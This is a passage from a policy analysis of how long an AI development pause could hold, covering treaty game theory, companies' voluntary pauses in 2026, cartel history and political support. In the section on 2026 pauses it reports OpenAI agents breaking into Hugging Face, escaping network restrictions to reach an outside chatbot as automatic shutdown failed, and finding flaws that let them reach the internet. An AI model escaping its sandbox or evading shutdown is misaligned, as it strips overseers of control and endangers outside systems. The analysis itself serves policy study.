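In his example, each country values survival at 1 and sole strategic control at an additional 4, which the countries split evenly if both race or both pause. Racing to develop AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one races and 40% if both do. Each country's payoff is then 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5 if both pause and 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0 if both race. If only one races, it gets 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2 and the other gets 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6. These payoffs give a ξ of ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383.

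With η set at 27, the most monitoring either country will fund is 1.5/27, or 0.0556 findings per month, about one every 18 months. The critical window is then 0.383/0.0556 = 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time drops below that at month 18.9, and from then on the agreement is not supportable. Monitoring could still deter a breach at month 24, but it would leave each country with a net payoff of 0.70, compared with 1.0 from racing, so neither would fund it.

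Calling the pause "supportable" doesn't mean that the hazard of collapse is low before month 18.9. At the start of the pause, the cheapest monitoring that deters the follower would have only a 32% chance of uncovering a breach in time. (This equals the weight on next year in the repeated game, because the risk of discovery now deters cheating as future rounds did there.) A government that cheated anyway, through bad judgement or because it valued victory more than Gan supposes, would succeed about two times in three. Even if both countries spent as much on monitoring as they were willing to, the chance of catching a breach at the start in time would be only about half. Racing also remains an equilibrium throughout, because if each country expects the other to race, both will, whatever monitoring they have bought.

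### What moves the date

Gan varies one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never supportable |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
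| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Diffusion provides 41% of the follower's initial progress instead of 81% | 2.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader, with no diffusion | never supportable |
| The countries are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| The leader would get 55% of control in a race instead of 50% | 10.8 |

The cost of monitoring and the growth of compute matter most, but a slow response also matters, since each month the leader needs to restart brings the date forward by about four months. Speed of response is one reason *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) favours agreements that countries can leave easily. If restrictions built into the chips enforce the agreement, a cheater that gets round them gains time while its rival works out how to switch off its own restrictions.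 If the parties rely on checking each other instead, either can cheat suddenly, but the other can respond at once.

The United States and China may be more closely matched than Gan's two countries, and the results for near-equal rivals are discouraging. In his model, the follower's own research is only as productive as it would be with 1.7% of the leader's compute. If the follower had as much compute as the leader but was still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months. Halving the cost of monitoring would lower the critical window to 3.45 months and make an agreement possible, but by Gan's equations the agreement could be supported for only about five months.

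If two countries have the same capability, a secret programme is ahead from its first day. Whether the agreement is supportable then depends on how large a lead has to be to be decisive. The agreement is never supportable if six months of full-speed progress is enough, but it is supportable until month 12.4 if 12 months is needed. The same date applies in the main example if a secret programme by the leader also speeds up as compute grows and wins with 12 months of progress. Gan otherwise assumes that the follower always has 12 months to respond.

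The planned length of the pause also matters. Gan's pause lasts 36 months. From month 31.8, a follower that cheated would not catch up before the leader resumed work, so under Gan's payoffs it would gain nothing from that kind of breach. In the main example this protection comes too late, almost 13 months after the agreement stops being supportable at month 18.9. If the countries had planned a pause of just under 26 months, fewer than 6.89 months would have remained at that point, and the protection would have begun as deterrence failed. This favors a planned end, at least while compute keeps growing, because a halt with no fixed end date never reaches this protected stretch. The argument is not conclusive, because a follower that had almost caught up when work resumed would still have gained something that Gan's payoffs do not include.

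### When the danger is too high or too low

The risks of catastrophe in these payoffs are much lower than those in Gan's simulation of AI development. In the simulation, a race from the start of the pause ends in catastrophe 80% of the time, and a 36-month pause that both sides respect cuts this to 2.3%. (The second figure assumes that the first country to finish removes the danger from the other's project. If both projects run to completion, a 24-month pause leaves the risk at 79% rather than 7%.)

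When a race is this dangerous, the leader would rather keep waiting than answer a breach. S is now larger than R, as in the game of chicken. The follower knows that the leader will not restart, so no amount of monitoring deters it. Despite the large gains from cooperation, the agreement becomes workable only after 6.1 months, when both countries have learned enough about safety for the leader to consider a race worth the risk. At the original monitoring cost, it then remains workable until month 10.4.

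Lower danger causes the opposite problem. When Gan reduces the risk of catastrophe at full speed from 75% to 25%, the threat to restart is believable from the first day. But the countries gain less from avoiding a race, so they will pay for enough monitoring only until month 0.1, or month 5.3 if monitoring costs half as much.

These results make it less certain that safety research will prolong an agreement. Gan extends the agreement to month 25.5 by requiring the follower to match the leader's safety work, which lowers the risk of catastrophe under cooperation from 10% to 6.8% and makes cooperation worth 2.6. He leaves the risks of a breakout and a race unchanged. But a country that broke out after two years of joint research would keep what it had learned. If progress in alignment halved all three risks, to 5%, 10% and 20%, his formulas would give payoffs of 3.7 for a breakout, 2.65 for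 cooperation and 1.6 for a race. The critical window would grow to 17.8 months, which is longer than the 12 months the leader has at the start. If the risks fell to zero, the window would be 54 months.

Given these payoffs, an agreement to hold back becomes harder to keep as superintelligence becomes safer to build. By the time the handoff window opened, each government would have less to fear from its own breakout and less reason to pay for monitoring the other. If the agreement collapsed then, AI would be less likely to end up outside anyone's control, but one government might still gain power over everyone else. The parties could make monitoring cheaper, or agree in advance how to share control, which would reduce what either would gain by breaking out.

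### What the dates rest on

Gan's paper is a single-author working paper. He used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the simulation code, and states that he checked all the output. The algebra of the main example is correct and short enough to redo by hand. The inputs are weaker. Gan writes that no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and control, and the follower's six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time come from the AI Futures Project's judgement. A shift of five percentage points in how the countries would share control after a race moves the date by eight months. He calls each date a boundary for the stated inputs, "not an estimated treaty lifetime", so 18.9 months shouldn't be used to forecast how long a real treaty would last. The pause in his example also starts once AI can automate engineering, whereas Plan A's long pause starts when AI reaches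 the level of top human experts.

The example also assumes that being overtaken is decisive. In the same calibration, if the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits out the full 36 months, the follower passes the leader's frozen position but then slows down, because it no longer has a leader to learn from. The leader resumes on schedule and still reaches the final milestone first, at month 39.6. If only that milestone matters, the follower gains nothing decisive by cheating. The response window in the main example is therefore the right measure only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for instance because a country could use it to disable its rival's project.

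Gan may also overstate how fast a secret programme would move, because he assumes the follower puts its entire normal research effort into the breach. A programme small enough to stay secret would probably need longer than 12 months. Scott Alexander estimates that a small hidden stock of chips would take somewhat more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage, though this is not directly comparable to the time needed to draw level with a rival that has stopped.

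Other simplifications could move the result in either direction. The countries decide once at each review date, with no chance to renegotiate, though the prospect of future reviews might give them more reason to comply. Every finding is true, so no one restarts a race because of a false alarm. And the only drawback of monitoring is the money and effort it takes, though it might also reveal secrets.

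The assumption that compute keeps growing matters most for the length of a halt. Gan's proof that the follower's catch-up time shrinks towards zero requires the follower's research capacity to grow. If the agreement also stopped both countries from adding chips, and nothing else made research faster, a secret programme would need the same time to catch up whenever it started. By a rough calculation from his equations, that time would be about 15 months, longer than the original 12 because the follower's compute would also stop growing while it was catching up. It would stay above the critical window of 6.89 months indefinitely, so there would be no closing date.

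Even with chip stocks frozen, better algorithms would eventually end the agreement, though more slowly than growing chip stocks would. If a threefold fall in the compute needed for a given result helps a secret programme as much as three times the chips would, the same equations show algorithmic progress of 3x a year ending the agreement at about month 25. At half that rate on a log scale, it would last about four and a half years, and at a quarter of the rate, almost ten. Those slower rates correspond to the guess that an early freeze on compute would slow algorithmic progress by a factor of two to four. All these figures depend on the payoffs Gan chose, so comparing them is more informative than any single figure. The comparison suggests that a halt on both training and chip production could last several times longer than a halt on training alone, provided that the parties could verify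 it.

Plan A cannot easily take that option, because the alignment work in its scenario depends on a growing supply of chips. Those same chips would shorten the time either side had to answer a breach.

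## Why companies' voluntary pauses and pledges lapse

Governments that sign a treaty can order their own companies to stop, but a company that pauses voluntarily cannot stop its rivals, and it has to keep choosing to pause while they gain on it. Anthropic and OpenAI each held back at times in 2026, and by the end of November both were asking for rules that would also cover their competitors.

### Who pays for a pause

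A company that pauses bears nearly all of the losses. Customers who want to use the strongest model and researchers who want to work on it can go elsewhere, and investors may decide they backed the wrong firm. The main benefit, a lower chance of catastrophe, goes to everyone, including rivals that did not pause.

A company can lose by pausing alone even when the frontier companies as a group gain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are five such companies, and that each month one of them pauses makes the world safer by an amount worth 2 to each of the five. If pausing costs the company 6 a month in lost business, it ends up 4 a month worse off, although the total benefit to the five companies is 10. Counting the benefit to the public would make the pause more worthwhile for the world but would not reduce the company's loss.

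A pause also costs a company more as rivals advance. Few customers switch because a model arrives a week late, but a company that falls far enough behind loses the revenue that would have paid for its next model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that only a few months often separate the leading American companies, and that Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind American ones, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

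OpenAI and Anthropic both say that holding back weakened their competitive position. OpenAI said so publicly about its September pause, according to Business Standard. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had withheld its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a lead of several months, according to the Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*. Fixed costs make a long pause even harder. The Common Dreams opinion piece *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* cites reports that Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade and cannot cancel about 80% of it.

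A company that holds back gets some of the benefit itself. Amodei, quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* by the blogger thezvi, says that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that competitors took much more interest in the practice once a few recruits had told them so. Investors didn't obviously object to Anthropic's latest delay either. Its shares rose about 7% on the morning of the news, though Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the stock that day. A company may therefore gain overall from a short, visible act of restraint, but it is much less likely to gain from a year's pause, because its losses would probably grow faster than its reputation improved.

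### Pledges that depend on what rivals do

A company can protect itself by promising to pause only if the others do. In the example, if all five pause together, none of them loses customers to another, so the cost to each might fall from 6 to 3, leaving each with 10 − 3 = 7 a month. A company that stayed out while the other four paused would do better, because it would get a safety benefit of 8 at no cost and pick up some of their customers. But if the others would restart in response, staying out would bring it a safety benefit of 0, so it would do better to pause and get 7.

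As with states, that threat works only if the companies can tell whether a rival has really stopped. They need a shared definition of stopping, a way to check that others meet it, and enough confidence in one another's promises for all of them to begin the pause.

Companies also have to decide who "the others" are. If the condition covers every rival, a single refusal releases everyone. If four companies pause without the fifth, each gets 8 minus a higher cost, say 5, because customers can switch to the fifth company. Each still gains 3 a month, but if the outsider's growing lead adds 1 to the cost every month, the gain disappears after three months. A company could therefore have good reason to make such a pledge and to abandon it a few months later.

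Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, committed the company to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect about 29 months later, on 24 February 2026, replaced that commitment with a conditional one. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

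The new condition exempts the company from pausing when a pause would hurt it most. Also, if every leading company adopted the same policy while they were nearly level, none would have to stop, because none would have a significant lead.

In June, Anthropic raised the possibility of a coordinated pause that the participants could verify (Felstead 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). Tech Trenches dismissed the idea as a pledge "that never has to be kept", because at least one rival will always refuse. That criticism is fair if every company has to join. A pledge that took effect once most leading companies had joined would be harder to dismiss, though the example suggests it might not last long.

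### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI's pauses followed security failures. In July its agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. On 18 August the company announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for models it meant to release. It used the time to secure its research systems and extend its monitoring, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer and went ahead on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). The company had tied the slowdown to meeting its own security standards, so it could decide when the slowdown ended.

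On 20 September, an OpenAI agent that was meant to work offline got past the network restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The automatic shutdown failed, and staff stopped the test manually two and a half hours after the alert. OpenAI halted that training run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and attacked its own systems to find other weaknesses, as NDTV Profit reports in *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*.

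OpenAI ended that pause after 11 days, resuming reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Teams of AI agents had tested the company's defences and found unknown software flaws that let them escape and reach the internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws before restarting, and it also barred internet access during frontier training, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. (NDTV dates the original incident to 2 September, but an 11-day pause fits 20 September.) OpenAI had planned the conditions for restarting but not the date, and it judged for itself whether it had met them. These reports appeared about three weeks after the restart.

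No incident prompted Anthropic's delay. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had put off pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to better protect the model against theft and improve its alignment. It had moved dozens of technical staff to this work and was moving more than 100 others. Smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei said he would extend the delay if security progress was unsatisfactory by January, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). The delay was still in effect in early December.

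Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait after training any model that advances the frontier. During the wait, it will not use the model for research meant to make later models more capable, though safety and security research may go ahead. The rule has no end date, but Amodei presents both measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

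None of these pauses ended because a rival pulled ahead. The August pause lasted its full two weeks, and the September one lasted until OpenAI said it had finished the repairs. This is evidence against the claim that competition makes every voluntary pause impossible.

The explanation may be that pausing hurt the companies less than continuing would have. A company whose agents attack outsiders risks lawsuits, official investigations and the loss of its customers' trust, so OpenAI had its own good reasons to stop and fix its systems. The problem in the example doesn't apply when a pause protects the company that makes it. Anthropic's delay is a better test because no incident forced it, but six weeks is short and the company kept selling new products. It released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

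Outsiders cannot check the delay either. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November schedule or will see when training starts. Anthropic mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, and the blog says something probably did move, because a false statement there would carry legal risk. But rivals who wanted to match the delay would need to know when it began and ended, and what work it covered.

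### Attempts to bind several companies

In a July statement called "Pacing the Frontier", senior employees of several leading companies acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the American government to support a worldwide effort to slow automated AI development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

Amodei took up the idea on 12 September in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed, among other things, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits to the rate of progress, with a waiver from antitrust law (The New Indian Express, *Who gets to set AI's speed?*). OpenAI's Sam Altman, SpaceXAI's Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed the essay that day.

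On 18 September, four AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, hoping to represent paying subscribers across the country. They argue that the companies have illegally agreed to compete less, and that subscribers will get less for their money. According to Huamani, they do not object to a company slowing down on its own. Felstead had warned in June that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause.

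Whether or not the plaintiffs win, the suit puts companies in an awkward position. American law lets each of them pause alone, but doing so puts a company at a disadvantage against its competitors. An agreement that would reduce this disadvantage may get them sued. Amodei had foreseen some of this and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain conversations about safety, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. Altman replied that companies needn't wait for an exemption or a new law before starting work, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. He may be right about shared testing standards, but a joint limit on the speed of development is much closer to what the plaintiffs are complaining about.

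OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since pursued shared standards. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three were working on a standards body, modelled on the one that oversees American brokers, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). They hope to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight, The Information reports in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would turn the companies' public safety commitments into practical benchmarks, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026).

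Federal law requires most American brokers to belong to the regulatory body that the plan takes as its model, and a government commission supervises that body. The plan has no such requirement, so an AI company could decline to join. ETV Bharat reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg has already rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards and thinks each company should answer for its own products.

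Meta did join the White House Accord of 29 September, along with Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (another name for SpaceXAI). The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). These measures might help expose a company that neglected its own safety rules. More of the industry signed because the accord required less of them. It doesn't oblige any company to slow down, and Common Dreams stresses that the whole commitment is voluntary and nonbinding.

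### How long cartels last

Nobody has measured how long competing AI companies can hold one another back, but economists have measured how long cartels last. Companies in a cartel are in a similar position, because they agree to restrict output or keep prices high although each could earn more in the short run by undercutting the rest. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (2006), a research review by Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow, found that cartels lasted about five years on average, but many broke up within a year while others survived for decades.

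The average is therefore a poor guide. If every cartel had the same constant risk of collapse and lasted five years on average, about 14% would last at least ten years. The actual pattern suggests that the risk is high at first and lower for cartels that survive the early period. Fragile cartels may simply fail first, so the pattern doesn't show that individual cartels grow stronger with age. Either way, it would be a mistake to apply the failure rate of new agreements to one that had already held for several years.

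Levenstein and Suslow found that new competitors and the need to adjust terms when conditions changed caused cartels more trouble than cheating did. In *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2011), their study of modern international cartels, they found that the risk of a break-up rose after 1995, when competition authorities began to pursue such cartels harder. Changes in how impatient individual firms were for income also affected the risk. Cartels that had agreed in advance how to compensate members when demand shifted were less likely to break up, while those that punished suspected cheats were more likely to.

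An agreement among AI companies would face most of these problems at once. New developers can enter, some of them abroad, and the technology changes so quickly that any limit would need frequent renegotiation. Companies with huge computing bills have reason to be impatient. The finding about punishment also counts against conditional pledges, which rely on the threat to restart, although cartels may punish members because they are already failing. All this suggests that an AI agreement would fall towards the short-lived end of the range.

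The comparison with cartels has serious limits. A cartel makes money for its members as long as it lasts, while a pause usually costs companies revenue and so should be more fragile. The plaintiffs in California would dispute this contrast because they think a joint slowdown would let the companies give subscribers less. Companies might also save money by training fewer models. The more profitable restraint is, the longer it should last, but the public would then have reason to doubt that its purpose was safety.

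Cheating is also easier to survive in a cartel than in an AI pause. A cartel member that loses sales to a cheat can cut its own prices and negotiate a new deal the following year, whereas a secret breach of an AI pause may be impossible to recover from. And the data on modern cartels come largely from those the authorities caught, so they are weak evidence about those that nobody noticed. The five-year average is therefore a poor basis for forecasting how long AI companies would honour a joint pause.

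### Why Amodei asks for a law

Amodei argues that legislation is needed because a single company that ignores the rules could endanger the public, however careful the others are. According to Diario TI, he wants compliance to be compulsory, as it is in aviation and medicine. The September essay had already argued that regulation "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily", a passage quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*.

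This is a stronger argument than the one from competitive disadvantage. The example with five companies assumed that every pause makes the world safer by the same amount, so four pauses provide four-fifths of the benefit. If the danger comes mainly from the least careful developer, four pauses may provide very little, and voluntary restraint would fail even if the four companies paused forever.

In June, Amodei asked for the government to be able to block or reverse the release of models that fail safety tests, as Turan (2026) reports in *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models*. His November proposal would also let regulators block training or internal use, and it would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors, except for safety work. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait. He prefers limits on capability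 to limits on computing power and would have an agency set the thresholds, but Diario TI notes that he suggests no values for them.

The wait he wants the law to impose is four to six times as long as the 14 days Anthropic has imposed on itself. One would expect this difference if waiting puts a company at less of a disadvantage when its rivals have to wait too, though critics can also call it hypocrisy.

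OpenAI made its own proposal on the same day. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, want flexible limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, which companies could raise in stages as their safeguards improve. They also want common standards, so that a careful company doesn't lose out to a faster one. But according to UA.News, they don't explain what governments would do or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. They favour a measure of capability based on how well a model predicts text, but OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that companies calculate it differently, so an inspector could not easily compare their results.

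Companies' requests for binding rules are evidence against the view that they will resist every restriction, and suggest that at least some of them would accept more restraint than they can sustain alone. A less flattering explanation is that established companies can afford to comply and newcomers cannot. The American Conservative argues that Amodei's rules would create a cartel for this reason. On the other side, UA.News cites the economist Alex Tabarrok, who says that companies usually capture their regulators slowly and out of sight, whereas the argument over AI is public.

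A company's motive for restraint matters less than one might think to how long the restraint lasts. A company that profits from a rule has a reason to keep it in force, but also a reason to make sure it restricts the company little. Because the thresholds still haven't been set, the company has plenty of room to do so.

A law would stop American companies from opting out or rewriting the terms on their own, but Amodei doesn't propose using one to stop AI development completely. He calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. Thezvi would like him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if all the relevant parties, including China, took part.

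## How political support for a halt fades or hardens

Even a halt written into law needs the support of later leaders and voters to last for decades. People who want a planned end to the delay expect that support to fade. Others fear that a halt will become too entrenched to end.

### Why support might fade

A new leader has little reason to protect a predecessor's policy. In October 2023, President Joe Biden signed an executive order that required developers to tell the government about their largest training runs. Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, less than fifteen months later. This is strong evidence that American AI policy can change with the president, but executive orders are among the easiest policies to undo, because revoking one takes no vote in Congress. A statute or treaty would be harder to drop, though presidents have withdrawn from treaties too. Plan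 A's deal, made in 2029, would have to survive the presidential elections of 2032 and 2036, while a twenty-year halt would have to survive five elections.

China has no competitive elections, but its current good relations with Washington also depend partly on Xi Jinping and Trump, who has two years left in office. When they met in November, Trump said they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

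Support may also fade because nothing bad happens. In 1974, leading biologists called for a pause on some experiments that combined genes from different organisms, because they feared creating dangerous microbes. Safety rules replaced the pause within two years. No disaster followed, and the American authorities began to relax the rules before the end of the decade. The case is good evidence that restrictions loosen when no disaster occurs, but it does little to show that loosening them is a mistake, because the biologists had also learned that the work was safer than they had feared.

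A successful halt on superintelligence would give people little evidence that it had been needed. Nobody would build the dangerous system, so there would be no disaster whether or not the danger had been real. Supporters of the halt would have no example like Hiroshima, which supporters of nuclear treaties could point to.

American polls do not yet show much decline in concern about the pace of AI development. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026) lists a 2023 poll in which 72% of voters preferred slower AI development, and an Ipsos poll from March 2026 in which 66% of Americans agreed that it needed to slow down. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll from October in which 64% said AI was developing "too fast". The questions differ, so the small decline may not reflect a change in opinion. During this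 period, companies kept releasing stronger models, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Nobody knows how well concern would hold up through ten years without such news.

As a halt goes on, people may also notice more of what they are giving up. The British government stopped fracking in England in November 2019 because it caused earth tremors. In September 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine had driven up gas prices, Liz Truss's new government lifted the moratorium. Rishi Sunak's government restored it about five weeks later. This is moderate evidence that a moratorium can end when keeping it means giving up more. But the change of leader may have mattered as much as the price of gas, and the quick restoration shows that the moratorium still had support.

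How much this matters for AI depends on what a halt forbids. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that under Plan A people would still get "abundance for everyone" while development was paused at human level. A halt that froze AI at its 2026 level would deny people much more, and its opponents could point to specific diseases that better AI might have cured.

Opponents of a halt would probably be well organised, because a few companies that each stand to gain billions from a restart can coordinate more easily than millions of people who each gain a little safety. In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of the largest models guard against catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the following month. A year later, he signed a milder law on transparency. The veto is moderate evidence at best of the companies'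 influence, because Newsom said he objected to the bill judging models by their size rather than by how people used them. The case also involves opposition to a proposed law rather than the gradual weakening of an existing one.

The people whom a halt would protect have also begun to organise. In March 2026, a coalition that included the conservative Steve Bannon, labour unions and faith groups published 34 principles for keeping humans in charge of AI, according to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI*. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that helped coordinate the effort, was spending $8 million on advertising in five states.

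Team Human's *#TeamHuman* is a petition by YouTube creators for "a global slowdown through international agreements". The campaign calls for governments to track specialised chips, and supports not building smarter-than-human AI until scientists agree that it is safe and the public consents. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, has promised to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels. The creators have more than 300 million subscriptions between them, but Diario TI's *Team Human reúne a creadores de YouTube para pedir límites* (2026) points out that this figure counts neither individual people nor signatures. A campaign like this may help to start a halt, but keeping one going would take an organisation that still had money and members in its fifteenth year.

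### How a pause could become a ban

Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett who co-wrote the MIRI draft) argued in 2023 that people who ask for a short AI pause may get an indefinite one. He estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would impose restrictions with no fixed end date that delayed advanced AI by more than ten years compared with a free market.

He described three ways this could happen. Governments could ban the technology openly, as many have banned human cloning. They could keep extending a temporary measure. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany shut its oldest reactors for what was meant to be three months. They never restarted, and the country closed its last reactors in 2023. Or regulators could set such strict requirements that hardly anyone met them. American law allows new nuclear plants, but the country's nuclear capacity has barely grown since 1990.

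Barnett thinks an AI pause would be extended by default because nobody knows how to prove that an AI system is safe. If a system might hide its intentions even from close inspection, a regulator that demanded proof could wait for decades. Restarting would also look more dangerous the longer the pause lasted, because unused compute would accumulate and allow unusually fast progress when the pause ended, a problem known as compute overhang. And people who had never worried much about superintelligence might defend the pause for their own reasons, such as protecting jobs.

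Recent polling makes it more plausible that the coalition for a halt could outlast the safety problem that motivated it. In an October poll for ABC News and the Washington Post, 65% of Americans saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs, while 33% saw a high risk of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. If researchers solved alignment, they would remove the less common fear and might make the other one worse, since companies could then automate more work.

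Some institutions that might harden a pause are already taking shape. Common Dreams reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a bill that would ban superintelligence and halt other advanced AI until a new federal regulator had set safety rules. Such a regulator would be blamed for any disaster after a restart but get little credit for the benefits, so it would have reason to wait. New York and Texas have paused permits for large data centres, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds*, and 61% of adults now oppose new ones in their area, up 12 points since the spring. General views of AI stayed stable over the same period, which suggests that many opponents object to the buildings more than to superintelligence.

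Barnett's historical cases show that hardening happens, but not that it is likely for AI. Germany had already passed a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power, and it had other sources of electricity. Banning human cloning deprived few people of anything they wanted. Bans on things many people want can fail even with strong legal protection. Prohibition was part of the American constitution and lasted less than fourteen years. Barnett also counts the 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests as one that hardened, because a 1963 treaty banned tests above ground. But the moratorium had already collapsed in 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing.

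He objects to a lasting ban partly because it would be hard to enforce. Using one estimate of the brain's computing power, he calculated that it should eventually be possible to train human-level AI with about 10^24 FLOP (the MIRI draft's upper limit), which cost around $1 million at the time. He thinks that as the price fell, keeping the ban for more than a few decades might require a global police state. He is uncertain about this, but he expects political support to harden while technical control weakens.

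### Whether both can be true

People who expect support for a halt to fade worry that the halt will end too early and in chaos, while those who expect support to harden worry that the halt will end too late or never, and that the world will lose the benefits of safe AI. Both groups can favour a planned end date. They disagree about how to protect the plan, because agencies and laws that are hard to repeal would make the halt less likely to end too early but more likely to last too long.

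Support for the same halt could fade in one period and harden in another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agreement has a 10% chance of collapsing in each of its first five years, while few institutions protect it, and a 2% chance in each year after that. It would have about a 53% chance of lasting ten years and a 36% chance of lasting thirty. With a constant 5% risk each year, those chances would be 60% and 21%. The agreement that hardens is more likely to fail early but more likely to last for decades. If it survived its first ten years, it would have a 67% chance of surviving another twenty, compared with 36% at the constant rate.

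If support for a halt hardens over time, the case for a deadline is weaker. A government that had kept an agreement going for ten years might give up control at the deadline, just as the agreement had become reliable. But hardening in one country isn't enough to keep an agreement going. If American voters came to see the halt as normal while Chinese leaders grew tired of it, the agreement would still end when China left.

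### American and Chinese policy at the end of 2026

Ortutay and Sanders report that Trump has resisted slowing AI down because he fears China would gain an advantage. He has called warnings about AI a "hoax", and he settled for the voluntary White House Accord.

In September, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. The White House calls it a dialogue on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The channel could help if, for example, an American company's AI agents broke into Chinese infrastructure and Beijing took it for a deliberate attack. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, investor Stephen Wu says the channel's value depends on what counts as an incident and who answers at each end.

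Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said that when Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Chinese state media said that Xi had called for the two countries to keep AI under human control (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety but gives no details of what they would require. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports a pledge of greater cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough.

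In these accounts, neither country commits to slower development. Just before the meeting, the United States had tightened its restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China, and China had threatened countermeasures. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, also quoted in The Straits Times, thinks an arms-control treaty for AI is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. He suggests that Trump feels free to approve talks because Trump is confident that America is ahead. If so, a Chinese advance could make Trump less willing to talk, even though it would make an agreement more urgent.

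### What American voters want

Most Americans favour slower AI development, but whether they favour a ban depends heavily on the alternative. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* reports a June poll in which voters chose between pairs of policies. Support for a ban was 21% when the alternative was mandatory safety standards and 63% when it was no rules at all. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI among their top two issues.

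| Poll in 2026 | Respondents | Question, in brief | Answers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, October | US adults | Is AI developing too fast, about right or too slow? | 64%, 27%, 8% | Ortutay and Sanders |
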